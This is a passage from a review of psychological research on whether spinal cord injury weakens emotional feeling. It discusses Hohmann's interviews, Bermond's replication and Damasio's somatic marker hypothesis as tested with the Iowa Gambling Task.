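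Hohmann's study can't settle these questions because he designed the interview to leave them out. He steered the men away from their thoughts and never asked how dangerous they had judged the lake to be, how unjust the insult, or how badly they had wanted to escape or hit back. Their evaluations came up only incidentally, in stories they told to illustrate how they felt. His scores are compatible with the men's evaluations having stayed the same or having weakened along with their feelings. Metcalf (1989), in *Patterns of Imagery in Various Emotions*, later asked 20 recently injured men and 20 able-bodied students about the thoughts and images that came with 24 emotions. The groups clearly differed in only one category, the inner focus of attention.

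Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, thought that Hohmann's quotations supported the same distinction. They read C.N.'s remarks as reports of reduced bodily responses alongside full mental ones, by which they meant appraisals and urges to act. This reading is fair for his worrying but accounts less well for the cigarette, where C.N. said he had felt no fear at all. Bermond and colleagues accepted that Hohmann's men, unlike their own patients, said that the loss of bodily responses made their emotions feel weaker.

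### Memory, expectation and the choice of interviewer

The study depends entirely on men remembering how they had felt, often more than a decade earlier. Hohmann admitted that several had trouble doing so, so he asked about specific incidents. Eleven men said they could not compare their grief before and after the injury, often because their grief over the injury itself had been too overwhelming to compare with anything earlier. This is mildly reassuring, because men who were willing to say so were probably not inventing their answers about fear and anger, though they could still have misremembered.

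Hohmann's instruction for choosing incidents was unbalanced, because the earlier experience had to be notable but the later one only had to be comparable. Bermond and colleagues pointed out that a man could follow this instruction by recalling the worst fright of his youth and then any later event of the same kind, even if he had much less at stake in it. The later fear would then seem weaker regardless of his injury. This is a serious objection to the overall totals. It explains the differences between levels of injury less well, since every man received the same instruction and none of the sacral group reported less fear.

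Hohmann's expectations could explain those differences. He asked the questions himself, he knew how high each man's lesion was, and he already believed that high lesions weakened emotion. Such an interviewer can, without meaning to, nod at one answer and probe another. In 1980 the rehabilitation psychologist Roberta Trieschmann argued that the results might reflect this kind of influence, or the men's wish to give answers Hohmann would welcome.

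Bermond and colleagues agreed with her and gave two reasons. Their own patients described phantom feelings in parts of the body that should have been numb, and spinal reflexes freed from the brain's control can strengthen sensations elsewhere. Hohmann's men apparently mentioned nothing like this and talked mostly about what they had lost, which made Bermond suspect that Hohmann had led them to do so. This is not quite fair to Hohmann, who reported that two men with low thoracic lesions had developed new erogenous zones on their backs, just above the point where sensation stopped.

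The other, more troubling reason is that the interviews may have influenced the men's answers. At the end of their own study, Bermond's team explained its purpose to the patients and mentioned that most theories give bodily feedback a role in how intense an emotion feels. About 20% of the patients then changed their view of how emotional they had become since the injury. A long conversation with a trusted psychologist who believed the theory might have had a greater effect than this brief explanation.

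Hohmann argued in his defence that an interviewer whom the patients did not trust was the greater danger. He had interviewed some of the men McKelligott had interviewed, and they contradicted what they had told McKelligott. When Hohmann asked why, they said that he was "one of us" and would understand, whereas they had not wanted McKelligott to think them oddballs. Some admitted that they had given McKelligott false information. Hohmann concluded that clinical reports are doubtful unless the interviewer has taken great care to win the patients' confidence.

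These admissions are good evidence against McKelligott's results but weaker evidence for Hohmann's, because the men made them to Hohmann, and a man who adapts his answers to one interviewer may do the same for another. People who have told two interviewers different things are also likely to assure the second that he got the truth. Bermond and colleagues replied that all their interviewers were able-bodied and that none had the impression that this interfered. They allowed that patients in the late 1950s, who had much poorer prospects, might have been more guarded. But an interviewer's impression doesn't settle the question either, because Hohmann's point was that patients can hide such things. Researchers could have tested both explanations by having an able-bodied and a paraplegic interviewer ask similar patients the same questions without knowing their lesion levels.

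### Could the men have misjudged their own feelings?

Even with a neutral interviewer, Hohmann's study would have had the problem that spinal injuries are not randomly assigned. In *More on James and the Physical Basis of Emotion*, Reisenzein and Stephan (2014) repeat Reisenzein's 1983 warning that other differences may produce the results of such comparisons. They consider the strongest studies to be those that arouse emotion in the laboratory and compare injured people with reasonably matched controls. That design avoids relying on old memories, but it loses the distinctive feature of Hohmann's interviews, in which each man compared his own feelings before and after his injury.

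Reisenzein and Stephan also describe how bodily signals could change what people report without changing the emotion. It can be difficult to judge how intense an emotion is, and people may use their pounding hearts and sweating palms as clues. Someone who has lost those clues might conclude that he is less afraid even though his fear is as strong as ever. W.E.'s remark about the exam fits this explanation, because he says he does not really feel afraid on the grounds that he has no tension or hollow stomach. James would answer that those sensations were the fear, so W.E. was reporting its absence. Hohmann's scores would be the same under either explanation.

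People seem to differ in how far they rely on bodily clues to judge their emotions. Bermond and colleagues cite work by Peter Tyrer, who asked healthy volunteers whether they judged their fear by bodily symptoms or by their thoughts, then gave them drugs that mimic some of adrenaline's effects on the body. Only those who went by bodily symptoms were sensitive to the drugs. Bermond's team inferred that bodily responses add to an emotion when the person treats them as important. If so, Hohmann may have encouraged the men to judge their emotions by the bodily sensations their injuries had removed when he asked them to attend to their feelings and set aside their thoughts.

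Despite these objections, the study kept its place in the textbooks. Bermond and colleagues complained that authors regularly cited Hohmann but seldom mentioned the studies that contradicted him. Since then, Macmillan's *Theories of Emotion*, from an introductory textbook, has used Bermond's results as evidence against James, while Pecchinenda and colleagues still describe emotional experience after spinal injury as markedly reduced. Trieschmann had called in 1980 for someone to repeat the study because, if Hohmann was wrong, therapists who relied on him would choose the wrong treatment for their patients.

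## 1974 to 1991: Attempts to check Hohmann's result

Nobody repeated Hohmann's interviews for 25 years, but several researchers tested his conclusion by showing spinal-injured people pictures, asking them to imagine emotional situations, or having strangers judge their descriptions of their feelings. Only one of these studies found less emotion in people with higher lesions, and only in response to pictures of attractive women.

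### Sexual slides and outside judges

For a 1974 dissertation on bodily and brain-based theories of emotion, Linton showed slides with sexual content to 20 quadriplegic men and 20 able-bodied men and found no difference in their reactions. If Hohmann was right about sexual excitement, the two groups should have differed. But looking at a slide is much milder than the encounters Hohmann's men had in mind, and it may cause too little bodily arousal for lost feedback to matter.

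In 1975, Jasnos and Hakmiller studied 24 patients with lesions between the fifth cervical and the first lumbar segment. The patients described their most intense experience of anger, irritation or fear since the injury. They also gave their thoughts and feelings about slides of attractive women, clothed or nude, while imagining that they were alone with each woman and that she was sexually available. In a third task, they responded to slides of injured women. Thirteen psychology undergraduates, who did not know the patients' lesion levels, rated the replies for arousal and discomfort. They rated the cervical patients as less aroused by the slides of attractive women than the thoracic and lumbar patients. The other two tasks produced no significant difference. Jasnos and Hakmiller nevertheless concluded that spinal injury reduces the ability to experience emotional feelings.

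Bermond and colleagues rejected that conclusion for four reasons:

1. A person can convey a strong emotion by describing either thoughts and urges or bodily sensations, and a high lesion leaves fewer sensations to describe. Judges who were looking for "arousal" may have mistaken a missing symptom for a weaker feeling.
2. Paralysis makes sex more difficult the higher the lesion is. A man who can barely move his arms may find it harder to imagine himself with the woman on the slide.
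3. All the cervical patients were in hospital, where sexual fantasy probably comes less easily, while most of the others did the tasks at home.
4. Long sexual inactivity lowers the output of sex hormones, which may reduce desire. The cervical patients had lived with their injuries for about nine years on average, against three for the others, and had probably gone without sex for longer.

The first objection matters most for studies of emotion in general, but it cannot fully explain this result, because it applies equally to all three tasks and the judges saw no reliable difference in two of them. The other objections concern sex, so they fit the pattern better, though there is little evidence for them. Bermond's team noted that patients tested at home scored higher than patients in hospital. But every cervical patient was in hospital, so the same gap would appear if the lesions themselves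 reduced arousal. The hormonal explanation is a guess, because Jasnos and Hakmiller did not report how long their patients had been sexually inactive.

The two tasks that showed no difference deserve more attention than they have had. If the judges did tend to give lower ratings to patients who mentioned few bodily sensations, that bias would have favored Hohmann's theory. Yet they saw no clear difference in the stories of anger and fear, the emotions his case mainly rests on. With only 24 patients, however, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

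### Imagined emotions and people with other disabilities

Lowe and Carroll (1985) asked 29 patients to imagine emotional situations and rate how strongly they would have felt eight emotions, including fear, anger, grief, affection and guilt, recently and before the injury. The ratings did not change after injury, and the 16 patients with cervical lesions rated their emotions no lower than the 13 with thoracic or lumbar lesions. The study compares lesion levels better than Hohmann's, which had only five men with cervical lesions.

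Imagined emotion is a weak substitute for real emotion, however, because someone can work out how frightening a fire would be without feeling any fear. The ratings may therefore reflect the patients' judgments of how dangerous or insulting the situations were more than their feelings. If so, the study is some evidence that evaluation survives the injury, but it is not evidence against Hohmann's claim about feeling.

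Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher (1988) compared people with spinal cord injuries with people who had other disabilities and with people who had none. Hohmann had no such comparison groups, so he could not separate the effects of losing bodily signals from those of becoming disabled. The only difference between the groups was that the spinal-injured people reported stronger fear since their injury, the opposite of what Hohmann had found. They also compared spinal-injured people who had lost more bodily feedback with those who had lost less, which tests the peripheral feedback hypothesis more directly. Deady (2007), in *Investigating Proximate Mechanisms and Ultimate Functions of Memory for Emotional Events*, counts the study among those that found no effect of spinal injury on emotional state, but does not mention the increase in fear.

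Metcalf tested injured men within six months of their injury, much earlier than the other researchers did. The only clear difference between these men and students was in the inner focus of their attention. He concluded that spinal injury does not necessarily affect the ability to experience emotions. His method may have missed a loss of feeling, though, because a person can picture a frightening scene vividly and still feel less afraid of it than he once would have.

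### Bermond's study: bodily sensations and evaluations scored apart

Bermond and colleagues wanted to repeat Hohmann's study without its faults. They recruited 37 patients who had lived with their injuries for 1.2 to 9 years (4.9 on average), so most had to remember less far back than Hohmann's men. Their lesions ranged from the fourth cervical to the fourth lumbar segment. None were sacral, because people with sacral lesions seldom go to rehabilitation clinics. The researchers told the trained assistants who did the interviews that bodily and brain-based theories of emotion were equally valid.

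Each patient had to recall a fright and an episode of anger from after the injury, and then one of each from before it. The two episodes of each emotion had to match in cause and in how much had been at stake for the patient, which Hohmann had not required. The interviewer asked what had happened and what the patient had felt, thought and done, and also how quickly the emotion came, how long it lasted and whether it turned into a different one.

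The patient then read a list of statements, adapted from a 1969 book by Davitz on the language of emotion, and marked those that applied. "Somatic" statements described bodily sensations, such as shaky hands or blood rushing through the body. "Mental" statements described either evaluations, such as having no control over the situation, or urges to act, such as wanting comfort or wanting to say something hurtful. Hohmann's scores had combined bodily feeling with everything else, whereas these scores separated bodily feeling from evaluation. The mental score still combined evaluations with urges, so a rise in it could come from either.

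| Average number of statements that applied | Before injury | After injury |
|---|---|---|
| Fear, mental (23 patients) | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Fear, somatic | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Anger, mental (32 patients) | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Anger, somatic | 4.7 | 4.8 |

The change in the mental score for fear was statistically significant (p < 0.05). The rise in the mental score for anger could easily have been due to chance.

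Surprisingly, the somatic averages did not fall, even though these patients had lost sensation from large parts of their bodies. For fear, the higher the lesion, the fewer bodily sensations the patient reported after the injury (a correlation of 0.50) and the further the somatic score had dropped (0.40). Since the overall average stayed the same, gains among the other patients must have offset the losses among those with high lesions.

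The mental scores did not reliably fall with lesion height as the somatic scores did. This suggests that patients can lose bodily feeling and keep their appraisals and urges, which counts against the stricter view that evaluation weakens in proportion to bodily feeling. But the evidence is thin. The correlation between lesion height and the change in mental fear scores was 0.17, in the direction the peripheral feedback hypothesis predicts. With only 23 patients, the true figure could be zero or as large as the 0.40 for the somatic scores.

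For anger, the somatic scores after injury correlated best with how much movement a patient had left (0.30), but the correlation with lesion level was 0.21, and the difference is too small to mean much in 32 patients. For fear, the scores had correlated best with lesion level. Bermond and colleagues suggested that people feel anger mainly in their muscles and fear mainly through the autonomic system. They cited a 1953 experiment by Ax in which anger tensed the muscles and fear activated the sweat glands. Their suggestion resembles Angell and Perry's reply to Cannon that the muscles distinguish emotions which the organs do not.

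The procedure may also have inflated the rise in mental fear. The patients described their recent emotions before lunch and their older ones afterwards, in a programme so tiring that some needed two days to finish. The researchers also counted "don't know" as "does not apply", so a tired patient who was unsure about an old fright would have received a low score for it, making the newer fright look stronger. The same bias would have lowered the somatic scores from before the injury, so bodily feeling may have declined even though the average stayed at 7.6.

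The fear comparison left out the 14 patients who could not describe two comparable frights. A patient who had stopped feeling afraid altogether would have had no recent fright to describe, so the comparison would have excluded the kind of patient who best supported Hohmann's result.

Even if the rise is real, it need not come from a change in the patients' emotional systems. A paralysed person often has less control over a dangerous situation. R.B., one of Hohmann's men with a low thoracic lesion, described a change of this kind. He said he was perhaps less shaken by a fright than he used to be, but so much had gone wrong since his injury that he always expected the worst and was bothered more. He thought the two changes roughly cancelled out, and Hohmann scored his fear as unchanged.

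### What the patients thought had changed

Bermond's patients ended the day by rating how their emotions had changed since the injury. For each of five emotions, they rated how strong the feeling was, how quickly it came, how long it lasted and how often it occurred, on 20 scales in all. Every patient took part, including those who could not recall matching episodes, although a few left some scales blank.

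| Intensity of feeling since injury | Weaker | Unchanged | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 5 | 19 | 12 |
| Anger | 5 | 17 | 14 |
| Joy | 5 | 18 | 11 |
| Grief | 0 | 19 | 15 |
| Sentimentality | 5 | 16 | 15 |

In Hohmann's study, 18 of 25 men had reported weaker fear and 20 weaker anger. Here only 5 of 36 reported either. The averages leaned towards more emotion on 18 of the 20 scales. The exceptions were the durations of joy and fear. The result for fear slightly resembles what Hohmann's lumbar patients reported, that their frights passed sooner than before.

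Nine of the 20 increases were statistically reliable when tested individually. Seven were in grief and sentimentality, and the other two were in the frequency of fear and the intensity of anger. People who have lost the use of their limbs have more to grieve and perhaps more to fear, so some of these changes may reflect their circumstances. The intensity of fear, which bears most directly on Hohmann's claim, did not reliably change.

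Bermond and colleagues calculated that an 18-to-2 split would occur by chance only twice in 10,000 times. This is the one-tailed figure, although they described it as two-tailed. The two-tailed figure is four in 10,000. Both figures overstate the evidence because the calculation treats the 20 scales as independent. The same patients filled in all of them, and someone who believes he has become more emotional will tend to mark many of them upwards. The ratings are still clear evidence that these patients did not generally think their emotions had faded.

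Bermond's team analysed the ratings of the 14 patients with cervical lesions separately because they had lost the most bodily signals. Their average ratings indicated increased emotion on 16 of the 20 scales, but only seven of the increases were reliable, and all seven concerned grief or sentimentality. The fear and anger ratings are therefore evidence against a large loss, but not evidence of an increase. They are still hard to reconcile with Hohmann's result, because all five of his cervical patients reported weaker fear and anger, and an effect that uniform should have appeared in a group of 14.

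The patients also contradicted Hohmann's suggestion that spinal-injured people often act out emotions they do not feel. When asked whether they now pretended to have emotions more or less often, Bermond's patients reported a change in only 16.7% of their answers, and these changes were evenly split between increases and decreases.

### Phantom sensations and changed minds

Bermond and colleagues thought their patients' phantom feelings helped explain why the somatic scores had not fallen further. Two rehabilitation physicians independently told them that such feelings were well known in their clinics. In 1983, Sjögren and Egberg had also reported that men with spinal injuries felt phantom sensations in the penis during sex.

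Phantom sensations make Bermond's study a stronger test of the peripheral feedback hypothesis than of James's theory or the constitutive hypothesis. These sensations do not come from the part of the body in which the patient feels them, so a patient who has them still lacks the feedback from that part that the peripheral feedback hypothesis requires. If such a patient's fear is as strong as ever, that counts against the hypothesis. James's theory and the constitutive hypothesis are about feeling the body, and this patient does feel it, whatever produces the sensation. Only patients who had lost both the sensations and the signals would properly test those two views, and the study did not single them out.

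After hearing the purpose of the study, 20% of the patients, roughly seven people, changed their minds, and Bermond's team used this as evidence against Hohmann. The changes also count against the team's own ratings, since if hearing about a theory could change a patient's account, his answers earlier that day cannot have been very firm. The statement lists are probably less vulnerable, because patients could mark whether their hands shook during a particular fright without a theory of how their emotions had changed.

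The team's view that bodily responses strengthen an emotion only if the person treats them as important also helped them explain experiments that seemed to contradict their results. Zillmann and others had found that arousal left over from exercise makes the next emotion feel stronger, suggesting that signals from the body add to emotion. Bermond's team replied that Valins had produced a similar effect in 1966 by playing people recordings of a quickening heartbeat that they believed was their own. Exercise might therefore work by drawing attention to the body or by changing how people interpret it.

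Valins's experiment shows that believing one's heart is racing can be enough to change an emotional evaluation. It doesn't show whether a heart that is actually racing also has a more direct effect. Drugs that block bodily arousal can help test this.

### Could both studies be right?

Bermond and colleagues took C.N.'s remarks to mean that C.N. had fewer bodily sensations but full appraisals and urges, and they interpreted both sets of patients the same way. Lloyd, Mayes and others had already interpreted Hohmann's quotations like this in a 1984 introductory textbook. On this view, the two studies disagreed only about whether the missing sensations made emotions weaker.

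This proposal fits C.N.'s anger if he still took the offence just as seriously. Bermond's mental statements also partly answer James, who would have called such anger a cold judgement. A patient who wants to say something hurtful wants to retaliate, which is more than judging that somebody has behaved badly.

But some of Hohmann's men seem to have lost part of the urge to act as well as the heat of their emotions. R.B. used to hit people without stopping to argue. He told Hohmann that since the injury he was "a lot slower on the trigger", no longer felt about to burst and could take time to think. A man who uses a wheelchair has good reason to hold back, so his restraint may have little to do with missing bodily signals. Still, he describes a change in his urges, not only in his bodily sensations. Hohmann never measured appraisals or urges, so nobody can check how many of the other men resembled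 C.N. and how many resembled R.B.

The studies by Hohmann, Lowe and Carroll, and Bermond also share weaknesses in method. All three relied solely on patients' own accounts of how they had felt before an injury that had since changed their lives. Hohmann's result could be an illusion if people generally remember their younger selves as more passionate, and Bermond's could be if they remember themselves as calmer. The groups were also small, particularly once divided by lesion level. Bermond's team cited other findings in support, including a 1987 study in which they found no general reduction in mood among 42 patients. But an unchanged mood doesn't show that reactions to a threat or an insult are unchanged.

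The case for a general loss of emotion after spinal injury was much weaker in 1991 than it had been in 1966. The later studies had larger cervical groups, some had better controls, and none found the loss except in responses to one set of sexual slides. Bermond's scores added some evidence that evaluations and urges survive even where bodily sensations decline.

### The result that stayed in the textbooks

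Hohmann's conclusion nevertheless remained standard. In 1999 the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose theory gives bodily signals a large role in emotion and choice, wrote that surveys of spinal-injured patients had established "one undisputed fact", that feeling is more impaired the higher the damage. According to Deady, he relied on Hohmann and on a 1994 study by Montoya and Schandry. Bermond's fear scores fit Damasio's claim if "feeling" means bodily feeling, but Lowe and Carroll had disputed in 1985 that the claim holds for emotional feeling in general.

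Deady also reproduces a graph from the 2005 edition of Kolb and Whishaw's introductory textbook on the brain. The graph adapts Hohmann's results to show fear and anger declining as the lesion gets higher. The claim appears again in Macmillan's *Losing Emotion*, a textbook figure captioned "Spinal cord injury blunts the emotional experience." The figure credits a 1995 textbook by Beatty, so a student would have to look that up before tracing the evidence to its source.

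Deady suggested that the contrary studies had had little influence partly because of their designs. He wrote that Lowe and Carroll, Chwalisz and Bermond had used loosely structured interviews like Hohmann's, which left room for experimenter bias. This is unfair to at least two of them, since Lowe and Carroll collected ratings and Bermond's patients marked fixed lists of statements. Deady's own study used standard questionnaires with 24 patients who had complete lesions at the sixth cervical segment. Deady, North and colleagues (2010) published the results in *Examining the effect of spinal cord injury on emotional awareness*. They reported that the patients rated themselves as more emotionally expressive than before their injuries, and complained that the view that spinal injury dampens emotion had persisted despite many studies that found no such effect.

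The literature remains divided. A review of 59 studies by Moro, Beccherle and colleagues (2023), *Massive body-brain disconnection consequent to spinal cord injuries drives profound changes*, concluded that spinal injury impairs emotional regulation, which it took to include emotional reactivity and the ability to tell emotions apart. Its database search covered only work from 1986 onward, too late to pick up Linton, Jasnos and Hakmiller, or Lowe and Carroll, although the reviewers also followed up references in the articles they found. They acknowledged that the results were inconsistent, and suggested that the methods varied too much and that researchers had mixed complete with incomplete lesions and recent injuries with old ones. Bermond's team had deliberately included partial lesions to separate the effects of lost sensation from those of lost movement, so some of the patients had kept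 more of their bodily signals than the level of their injury would suggest.

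## 1991 to 2006: Whether good choices depend on bodily signals

Studies that ask people how their emotions have changed since an injury rely on their memories, but researchers can observe choices directly. In 1991 Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa proposed that signals from the body help people make good decisions. If so, a person whose brain no longer receives many of those signals might choose badly, regardless of how they describe their feelings.

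In *The somatic marker hypothesis*, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) trace the proposal to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. One patient, known as EVR, had lost this area on both sides after a brain tumour. He scored normally or better on tests of attention, memory and social knowledge, but he could not plan ahead and chose unsuitable friends and business partners. Patients like him also responded abnormally to emotional material, both in their bodies and in what they said they felt. Damasio suspected that this caused their bad decisions.

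### How a bodily state could mark an option

Suppose a man is considering a business deal with a friend who once cheated him. On Damasio's account, his decision goes roughly as follows.

1. When the friend cheated him, he was upset and his body reacted. His ventromedial prefrontal cortex stored a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
2. As he imagines the new deal, this area reactivates the link. Through the hypothalamus and brainstem, it makes his heart, gut and skin react somewhat as they did before.
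3. Signals from his body return to the brain, where the insula and the somatosensory cortex register the change.
4. The registered change is the somatic marker. It marks the deal as bad and inclines him to avoid it. He can then reason carefully about the few options that still look promising.

Damasio called this the body loop. He also proposed a shortcut, the as-if loop, in which the brain areas that would have set off the bodily reaction act directly on the areas that register it. The man's brain then represents a churning gut although his gut is not churning. The shortcut is faster and does not need a working connection to the body.

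*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* contrasts Damasio's account with the James–Lange theory, since Damasio used bodily signals to explain decisions rather than feelings. He also thought that a somatic marker could work without the person noticing it. So if patients who have lost signals from the body choose badly, this would show that good choices depend on those signals, but not that people have to feel their bodies to choose well.

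The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls objected in 1996 that the brain does not need bodily signals to guide choice. The man's brain must already have assessed the deal as bad to produce the right bodily reaction, and it could use that assessment to guide his behaviour directly. Damasio's group had already answered that the system is ancient and works well. That may explain why the brain uses bodily signals, but it must still assess the deal first. Even if Damasio is right that good choices depend on these signals, the marker may only pass on or strengthen an evaluation that the brain has already made, as the adjusting hypothesis holds.

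### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues designed a card game to reproduce their patients' difficulties in the laboratory. The player receives $2,000 in play money and picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty. The experimenter says that some decks are worse than others and that the player must avoid the worst ones to do well, but does not say which decks those are or when the game will end.

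| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Total won | Total lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

In the first study, from 1994, 44 healthy people gradually moved to the good decks, C and D. Six patients with damage that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept preferring the bad ones. EVR played on several occasions and never learned, whereas healthy players improved with practice.

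Two years later Damasio's group at Iowa measured skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become active. Seven patients with frontal damage and a group of healthy players all responded after wins and losses. The healthy players also began to respond in the seconds before they picked a card, and more strongly before picking from a bad deck. The patients did not develop this anticipatory response. Damasio's group concluded that the patients lacked the marker that would have led them to avoid the bad decks.

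Skin conductance, however, measures a signal that the brain sends to the body. It does not show whether the body sent a signal back, or whether that signal influenced the choice. A player might sweat because he already expects to lose. In 2003, Amiez and colleagues used a simpler version of the task and found that monkeys' skin responded after they had chosen, while they waited for a reward. To find out whether the returning signals matter, researchers had to study people who no longer received them.

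### The game after spinal cord injury

In *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, North and O'Carroll (2001) gave the task to 20 people with complete tetraplegia from injuries at the sixth cervical segment and 20 healthy people matched for age, sex and education. Based on Damasio's theory, the researchers expected that the patients might take more risks, but the groups did not differ significantly in which cards they chose or how much money they finished with.

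Most of these patients probably could not have produced the anticipatory skin response that the Iowa group had treated as the sign of a marker, because they had no sympathetic outflow to make their palms sweat. They still learned the game, but this does not refute Damasio's theory, because he treated sweating as only one sign of a wider bodily reaction and never claimed that sweating itself guides choice.

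The patients still received signals through the vagus nerve and from the face, and hormones still reached the brain in the blood. North and O'Carroll suggested that these routes may matter at least as much as the spinal cord. Hormones probably don't explain how the patients performed in this game, because a marker has to distinguish one deck from another within seconds, and a hormone still circulating from the last loss cannot do that. Adrenaline, the fastest candidate, hardly rises in people with spinal cord injuries in the neck.

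The vagus is more plausible, but the direct evidence for it is weak. In 2004 Martin and colleagues tested epilepsy patients with implanted vagus nerve stimulators. With the stimulator on, they began with the bad decks and moved towards the good ones, and with it off they did the reverse. Overall, they did equally well either way.

The spinal study was also small. With 20 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was large, about 0.9 standard deviations. It would probably have detected a deficit as severe as that of the frontal patients, but it could easily have missed a mild one. In 1998 Bechara's group reported a mild deficit in 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Dunn and colleagues gave this little weight because the group had published it only as a conference abstract. People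 with PAF later did better at the game than healthy controls, which a small, undetected deficit can't easily explain.

### What players know about the decks

The Iowa group's best-known claim was that bodily signals guide people's choices before they know which choices are good. In 1997 the group interrupted ten healthy players and six frontal patients at regular intervals to ask what they understood about the game. Healthy players appeared to sweat more before bad choices, and to favour the good decks, before they had a hunch about which decks were good. About 30% of the healthy players never fully worked out the game but still played normally, while half the patients worked it out and still chose badly.

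Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions had been too vague. Players may not mention a half-formed idea when someone asks them to say everything they know. So Maia and McClelland put the original questions to 20 students and more specific ones to another 20. The second group had to rate each deck, name the one they would choose if they had to keep to it, and estimate how much it won or lost on average. They also estimated each deck's usual win, how many of ten cards carried a loss, and the size of the average loss. From these three answers the researchers calculated what each student should expect from a card:

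expected result = usual win − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

A student who understood deck B perfectly would arrive at 100 − (1 ÷ 10) × 1,250, a loss of $25 a card.

Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks that had paid that player best so far. They did this because deck B gives nine wins before its first penalty, which makes it a sensible early choice. From the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most students could identify one of their two best decks. They identified such a deck more reliably than they chose from one, and nearly all who chose well could give figures that justified the choice. The other group played about equally well, so the detailed questions did not seem to have taught these students the game.

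This removes the main reason for thinking that unconscious markers guide healthy players. But Maia and McClelland acknowledged that it does not prove conscious knowledge guides them instead, since people might choose first and work out their reasons when asked.

It also makes the spinal study less informative about emotion. A man with tetraplegia who knows that deck B loses money can avoid it by what James would have called a cold judgement. His good play shows that he can choose well without signals from the spinal cord, but not whether he felt dread as he reached for the deck or whether the deck seemed threatening to him.

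Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that a player can know all about the decks and still need a marker. Their central claim was that emotional signals help people reason, whether or not those people are conscious of the signals or the facts. They pointed to the frontal patients who knew which decks were bad, chose them anyway and showed no anticipatory skin response. If knowing that a deck is bad were enough to make people sweat, these patients should have sweated too.

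Dunn and colleagues called this "a retreat" from the group's earlier emphasis on unconscious guidance. The question about the patients is a good one, but it can be answered without somatic markers. As Maia and McClelland had already pointed out, the injury could have stopped what the patients knew from affecting either their behaviour or their sweating. In that case, the injury caused both the missing skin response and the bad choices, and neither caused the other.

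Maia and McClelland (2005) added that the patients may just have trouble changing a preference once they have formed it. The $100 decks look best at first, so players learn to prefer them and then have to stop. Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people. Damasio's group had argued that a marker might be what makes a person stop. But the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also connects directly to the striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting actions, and damage to the parts that receive these connections causes the same trouble with changing preferences. The brain therefore seems to have a way to change a choice without involving the body.

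Other results weaken the link between skin responses and good choices. Crone and colleagues tested 96 students on a modified version of the game and divided them into good, moderate and poor players. Only the good players responded more strongly before choosing a bad deck, although the moderate players also learned the game. Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. People still preferred the good decks, but they sweated more before choosing from them. Sweating may therefore reflect how much is at stake rather than whether the deck is good or bad. Damasio's group answered that a marker can be positive as well as negative. If so, the brain needs another signal to tell the two apart, and the group had not found one. Cannon had raised much the same objection to James's theory.

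After reviewing this evidence, Dunn and colleagues concluded that the Iowa Gambling Task could no longer serve as the main support for Damasio's theory. They thought he had identified the relevant brain areas reasonably well, since damage to several of them does impair performance on the task. But they thought the theory lacked good evidence that bodily signals cause people to choose well.

### Whether damage to the body could refute the theory

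Suppose a woman has lost every nerve connection between her brain and body, and her blood carries no hormones to her brain. If she still won at cards, Damasio could say that her as-if loop had taken over, since it is entirely inside the brain and no injury to the body or spinal cord can remove it. If she lost, he could treat the result as support for his theory. Dunn and colleagues rightly thought that this made the theory very difficult to disprove with such patients.

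The theory combines two claims, however. The first is that good choices require signals from the body. North and O'Carroll's result is evidence against this for signals that travel up the spinal cord, but it does not test signals carried by the vagus. The second claim, which no bodily injury can refute, is that good choices require only that the brain represent a bodily state, whether real or simulated. Anyone who explains the spinal patients' success by the as-if loop has accepted the second claim and given up the first, at least for those patients. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, made a related complaint that Damasio's theory had never been clearly formulated and covered at least two hypotheses with different predictions.

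A rule for when each loop operates would make the theory easier to test. Bechara suggested in 2004 that people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable. Nobody has explained why, but the rule implies that people with neck injuries should do worst early in the game, when they know least about the decks. If they learned as quickly as anyone else from the first cards, even in a version of the game too complicated to work out consciously, a defender of the theory would have to drop the rule or show that signals through the vagus nerve were enough. Dunn and colleagues also proposed testing patients soon after their injuries, before they could have learned to rely on the as-if loop.

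The second claim has to be tested in the brain. Both loops end in the areas that register the state of the body, particularly the insula and the somatosensory cortex. If people with extensive damage to those areas could still choose well under uncertainty, that would be strong evidence against both versions of the theory. The evidence so far, from another conference abstract by Bechara's group, favors the theory. Twelve patients with damage to these areas on the right side chose badly, although six with damage on the left did not. But these areas have other functions, so the bad choices do not show that the patients lacked markers.

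Brain scans could also help test whether the as-if loop explains the success of players with spinal cord injuries. If it does, the brain areas that represent the body should become active before these players reject a bad deck, and those with more of this activity should play better.

A defender could still argue that these patients learned what losing feels like while their bodies were intact, and that their brains now reproduce the feeling. The psychologist William Marston had similarly suggested in 1928 that people build their emotions from bodily sensations and later remember them without needing the sensations. Lloyd Morgan had raised the same kind of objection to Sherrington, who answered it with a nine-week-old puppy. An equivalent answer here would require a person who had never received normal signals from the body but still learned to avoid the bad decks.

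## 2001 to 2008: Patients with pure autonomic failure

People with PAF do not meet that requirement, because their illness usually begins in middle age or later, after decades of normal bodily signals. Studying them is still useful because their organs stop reacting to danger, effort and excitement, yet they can walk, use their hands and feel touch all over their bodies. Between 2001 and 2008 the psychiatrist Hugo Critchley, the autonomic specialist Christopher Mathias and several colleagues studied how these patients make choices, learn about threats, recognise emotions and respond to other people's feelings.

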